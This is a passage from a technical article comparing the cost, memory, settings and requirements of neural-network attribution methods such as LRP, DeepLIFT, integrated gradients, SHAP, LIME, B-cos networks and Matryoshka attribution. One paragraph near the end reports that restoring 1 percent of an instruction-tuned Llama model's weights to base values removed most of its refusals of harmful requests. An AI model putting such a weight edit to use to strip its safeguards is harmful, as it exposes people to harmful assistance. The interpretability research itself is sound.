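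These errors matter little for a table with 13 columns, because 12 passes are still far fewer than a sampling method needs. A user who wants NNexplainer's scores for one output can also easily avoid them by multiplying the same matrices from the left, which gives the same numbers with about one pass of computation.

### Small tables and large images

When there are few features, parallel hardware can do the extra arithmetic in little additional time. A graphics processor (GPU) performs thousands of calculations at once, and a small network with a single input leaves most of that capacity idle. Thirteen columns use some of the idle capacity, and the processor loads each weight only once for all of them. The forward calculation may then take about as long as one forward pass, despite doing 12 times the arithmetic.

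The backward order has its own overheads. *Fitting Large Nonlinear Mixed Effects Models Using Variational Expectation Maximization* (2026) notes that when the numbers of inputs and outputs are both small, these overheads dominate, so forward-mode differentiation can be faster even with more inputs than outputs.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. Even if a GPU could process 256 columns in the time of one, the forward calculation would need 588 rounds. It would also need a matrix of 150.5 million coefficients for a layer of 1,000 units, or about 600 megabytes at four bytes each, whereas the backward calculation passes down just 1,000 numbers for the same layer. In the first convolutional layers most coefficients are zero, because each unit depends on a small patch of the image, but the patches grow with depth.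 A language model prompt of 1,000 tokens, each represented by 4,096 numbers, has even more input values, about 4.1 million.

Neither Oh nor Viaña has encountered this limit, because NNexplainer handles only tabular data and Viaña's software has no convolutional layers. Anyone who extends these methods to images will probably have to reverse the direction in which they propagate contributions.

### The cost of a gradient and its memory

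Research on automatic differentiation gives guaranteed limits on the computation needed for derivatives, and these apply to more than matrix products. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing all derivatives of a function with n inputs and m outputs takes the equivalent of n·c evaluations of the function in forward mode and m·c in reverse mode, where c is always below 6 and typically between 2 and 3. *Automatic Differentiation in ROOT* (2020), which concerns a software framework for data analysis, gives tighter limits. Forward mode takes less than 3 evaluations per input variable, and reverse mode takes at most 4 for the whole gradient of one output. For 13 features and one output, these limits are 39 evaluations in forward mode and 4 in reverse mode.

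LRP changes some of the factors in this calculation but keeps its structure. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), LRP needs one forward and one backward pass, and the extra computation for its rules depends on the implementation. The paper reports that, in practice, LRP has taken no more than ten times the original computation.

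Reverse mode is fast, but it needs memory to store the forward-pass results that the backward pass uses, as *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) explains. For the example network, it has to store 13 inputs and 192 activations, or 205 numbers in total. The forward calculation can discard each matrix once it has computed the next, but a single matrix already holds 64·13 = 832 numbers. The network would need more than 13 hidden layers of 64 units before its stored activations outnumbered the entries in one of these matrices.

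Storing every activation in a large network can exhaust a GPU's memory. Checkpointing reduces memory use by keeping the activations of only some layers and recomputing the others during the backward pass. With 100 layers, a program can keep every tenth one and recompute ten at a time, so it holds the activations of about 20 layers instead of 100. *Differentiable Programming for Plasma Physics* (2026) gives the general result for simulations, which is that memory use falls from an amount proportional to the number of steps to one proportional to the square root of that number, with at most one extra forward evaluation.

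### Steps and samples

Integrated gradients needs a forward and a backward pass for each point it samples on the line from the reference to the input. Captum, a widely used attribution library, uses 50 steps by default. Too few steps break completeness. For the small network's input (2, 1) and the reference (0, 0), the exact contributions are 6.67 and −2.67, which add up to 4. Five steps, with the derivatives taken at the end of each, give 6.4 and −2.8, which add up to 3.6. Fifty steps give 6.64 and −2.68, which add up to 3.96.

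Koenen and Wright report that the software packages zennit and innsight use the point at the end of each step, while deeplift uses the midpoint. With five steps, the midpoints give 6.8 and −2.6, a total of 4.2, so two programs can give different results for the same method with the same settings.

By default, LIME's Python package runs the model on 5,000 altered versions of a text or table row, or 1,000 of an image. Kernel SHAP in the SHAP package defaults to 2M + 2,048 sets of features, where M is the number of features, or to every set if there are fewer. With 13 features, that is 2,074 sets. For each set, Kernel SHAP fills in the absent features from every row of a background dataset, so 100 background rows require 207,400 forward passes. DeepSHAP also averages over background data, but *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that DeepSHAP usually needs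 far fewer samples than Kernel SHAP or LIME.

### Measured times

Oh gives no timings for NNexplainer, so its speed can only be inferred from its formula. *From Classification to Segmentation with Explainable AI* (2023), a study of crack detection, timed several of the other methods on 256 × 256 images using one GPU. Gradient × input took 0.251 seconds per image, while LRP and DeepLIFT took about one second each. DeepSHAP was slower because it repeated DeepLIFT for 10 background images, and integrated gradients with 50 steps was the slowest.

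In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), DeepLIFT took 0.0456 seconds per text, with about a tenth of the processing load of integrated gradients with 300 steps. The difference should have been more than a factor of 100 if the steps had run one after another, so the software probably processed many of them at once. DeepLIFT was also less faithful than integrated gradients on all four datasets. Removing its highest-ranked words changed the prediction less, and keeping only those words preserved the prediction less well.

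Sampling methods vary more in running time. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) tested various types of model on an 80-core server. One SHAP explanation took about 30 seconds on average, or 90 seconds for the more accurate models, while LIME took about 0.1 seconds. SHAP accounted for 27.6 of the project's 35.6 days of computation.

Every method finishes quickly on small tables, so the choice depends on whether additional runs of the network are useful. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) found gradients much faster than LIME, and LIME much faster than SHAP, on three small datasets. The average rank correlation between LIME's scores and the gradients was between 0.84 and 0.94, so LIME's extra runs mostly reproduced the ranking from a single backward pass. SHAP's correlation with the gradients was only 0.26 to 0.30. Part of that difference is expected, because SHAP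 measures contributions and a gradient measures sensitivity.

The implementation can affect running time as much as the number of passes does. Koenen and Wright compared their R package innsight with five Python packages without using a GPU. In tests that added layers to fully connected networks, innsight was 10 to 15 times slower than captum and zennit for the same methods. When the networks had many outputs, innsight matched or overtook the other packages on LRP and DeepLIFT, because it computes the scores for several outputs together while the others repeat the calculation for each. All the packages finished within a few seconds.

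### What each method needs

Speed is irrelevant if a user lacks something the method requires. This table lists the requirements and the cost of explaining one output:

| Method | Access | Rules for the network's operations | Other data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNexplainer | Weights and activations | Transformation rates | None | About one pass per feature |
| Front-propagation | Weights and activations | Slopes | None | About one pass per feature |
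| Re3 | Weights and activations | ReLU masks | None | One pass per feature or per output, depending on the order |
| LRP | Weights and activations | A propagation rule for every operation | None | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| AttnLRP | Weights and activations | As for LRP, plus attention, normalisation and gates | None | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| DeepLIFT | Weights and activations | A multiplier for every nonlinear operation | A reference input | 2 forward, 1 backward |
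| DeepSHAP | Weights and activations | As for DeepLIFT | Background data | As for DeepLIFT, for each background input |
| RelP | Weights and activations | As for LRP | A patch prompt | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Ordinary derivatives | A reference input | 1 forward, 1 backward per step |
| LIME | Outputs | None | A way to remove features | 1,000 to 5,000 forward |
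| Kernel SHAP | Outputs | None | Background data | Over 2,000 forward per background row |

Oh claims that NNexplainer needs nothing beyond the trained weights. This is true in that the user supplies no extra data, but the method still uses zero as its reference.

Propagation needs a rule for every operation in the network, which limits the networks the software accepts. Viaña's package covers fully connected, dropout, softmax and batch normalisation layers and common activation functions. innsight can convert PyTorch-style models only if their layers form a simple sequence, although users can describe other models by hand. The crack-detection study treats networks with skip connections as unsuitable for LRP and recommends DeepSHAP for them. However, DynamicLRP handles skip connections in transformers, so this is a limit of particular implementations.

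Even where two packages support the same network, their rules may differ. Koenen and Wright checked innsight against the five Python packages on 1,600 untrained networks. Most scores agreed to within one millionth, but innvestigate gave different results for the alpha-beta rule whenever the network had biases, because it splits biases into positive and negative parts differently. The DeepSHAP scores from shap also differed from those of captum and innsight, mainly because shap treats max pooling layers differently. A report of such scores should therefore name the software and version as well as the method.

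Propagation methods can also explain some models that were not trained as neural networks. Samek and colleagues describe "neuralization", which rewrites an existing model as a network with the same output, without retraining. It works for k-means, which sorts data into clusters, and for kernel density estimation, which estimates how common inputs of a certain kind are. LRP can then show which features put an input in its cluster.

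### B-cos networks

Another approach is to build a network whose own computation provides the explanation. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replaced the weighted sum in each unit with

‖x‖ · |cos(x, w)|ᴮ · sign(cos(x, w)),

where the weight vector w has length 1, ‖x‖ is the length of the unit's input, and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between them. With B = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. A larger B reduces the output of units whose weights point in a different direction from the input. For the input (3, 4) and the weights (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 with B = 1 but 1.8 with B = 2. Weights of (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as the input and give 5 in both cases. Training for high outputs on the correct class therefore pushes the weights to resemble patterns in the images.

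For a given input, each unit is equivalent to a weighted sum with weights |cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹ · w. The weights in each layer form a matrix, and multiplying these matrices through the layers gives a single matrix, as in Re3. The resulting contributions add up to the output. Böhle and colleagues also encode each colour value r together with 1 − r, so that black pixels can contribute too.

Developers have to train a B-cos network from scratch. On ImageNet, the B-cos version of VGG-11 was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one (69.6 against 69.0 percent), but accuracy fell from 73.3 to 71.7 percent for ResNet-34 and from 77.3 to 75.4 percent for Inception v3. Training and inference took up to 60 percent longer. To test the explanations, Böhle and colleagues arranged nine images of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive score for each class fell on the image of that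 class. The built-in contributions scored close to perfect and beat every other method tested on the same networks.

That test shows that the contributions distinguish between classes, which those from LRP's positive-only rule fail to do, but not that they predict the effect of changing the input. In the example with B = 2, the second feature gets a contribution of zero because its weight is zero. But raising it from 4 to 5 turns the input vector away from the weight vector and lowers the output from 1.8 to 1.54. The single matrix reproduces the output exactly, but its entries change with the input, so they are not derivatives. A B-cos network also doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

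### Matryoshka attribution

Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, trains scores for an ordinary network's components to preserve the original answer while mixing in activations from a second prompt. At every training step, the method draws a number k and lets component i, whose current score is sᵢ, keep this fraction of its own activation:

αᵢ = sigmoid(sᵢ + c),

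with c chosen so that the fractions add up to k. With scores of 2 and 0 and k = 1, c is −1 and the fractions are 0.73 and 0.27. Since k varies from step to step, one set of scores ranks the components for circuits of every size.

Arora and colleagues used 500 pairs of prompts, with one backward pass each, to rank whole attention heads and feed-forward layers. They used 5,000 pairs to rank individual neurons and the connections between components. Using more pairs doesn't necessarily take more compute, since they computed integrated gradients on 100 to 1,000 pairs but with up to 30 backward passes per pair. Other methods that train scores need a separate run for each circuit size, which takes about 50 times as much compute.

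However, the training produces one ranking for a whole task, whereas AttnLRP can explain a single prompt. It also requires many prompt pairs with known answers. On the public leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the method scored 5.6 on average and the runner-up 1.95. The benchmark measures how well the model keeps its preference for the right answer when other activations replace those of the low-ranked components, which is close to the method's training objective. On a second measure, which gives more weight to very small circuits, integrated gradients did slightly better for some types of component.

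The scores are not contributions in the usual sense. Adding 10 to every score would change every c by −10 and leave the fractions unchanged, so the total of the scores has no meaning. Arora and colleagues point out that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues therefore does not apply to their method. The drawback is that the scores rank components without dividing the output among them.

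The same training can also locate changes in a model's weights. Arora and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its base version, the model before instruction training. Restoring 1 percent of the weights to their base values removed most of the model's refusals of harmful requests and lowered its accuracy on a set of maths problems only from 81.0 to 79.5 percent. This took 9,600 backward passes and access to both sets of weights.

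### Models behind an API

Many people can use a model only through an API (application programming interface), which accepts an input and returns an output. They cannot see the model's weights, activations or gradients, so they cannot use the propagation methods, integrated gradients or Matryoshka attribution. They can still use LIME or Kernel SHAP, or remove one feature at a time, if the service returns a numerical score, but LIME's default settings would take 5,000 requests to explain one text.

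Some language model services return the logarithms of token probabilities. The difference between two of these equals the difference between the tokens' logits, because the softmax total cancels out. A user can therefore measure how removing a word changes that difference. A service that returns only text doesn't provide these values. The user could apply AttnLRP to a similar model with public weights, but the contributions would describe that model. The provider would have to compute the propagated contributions for the original.
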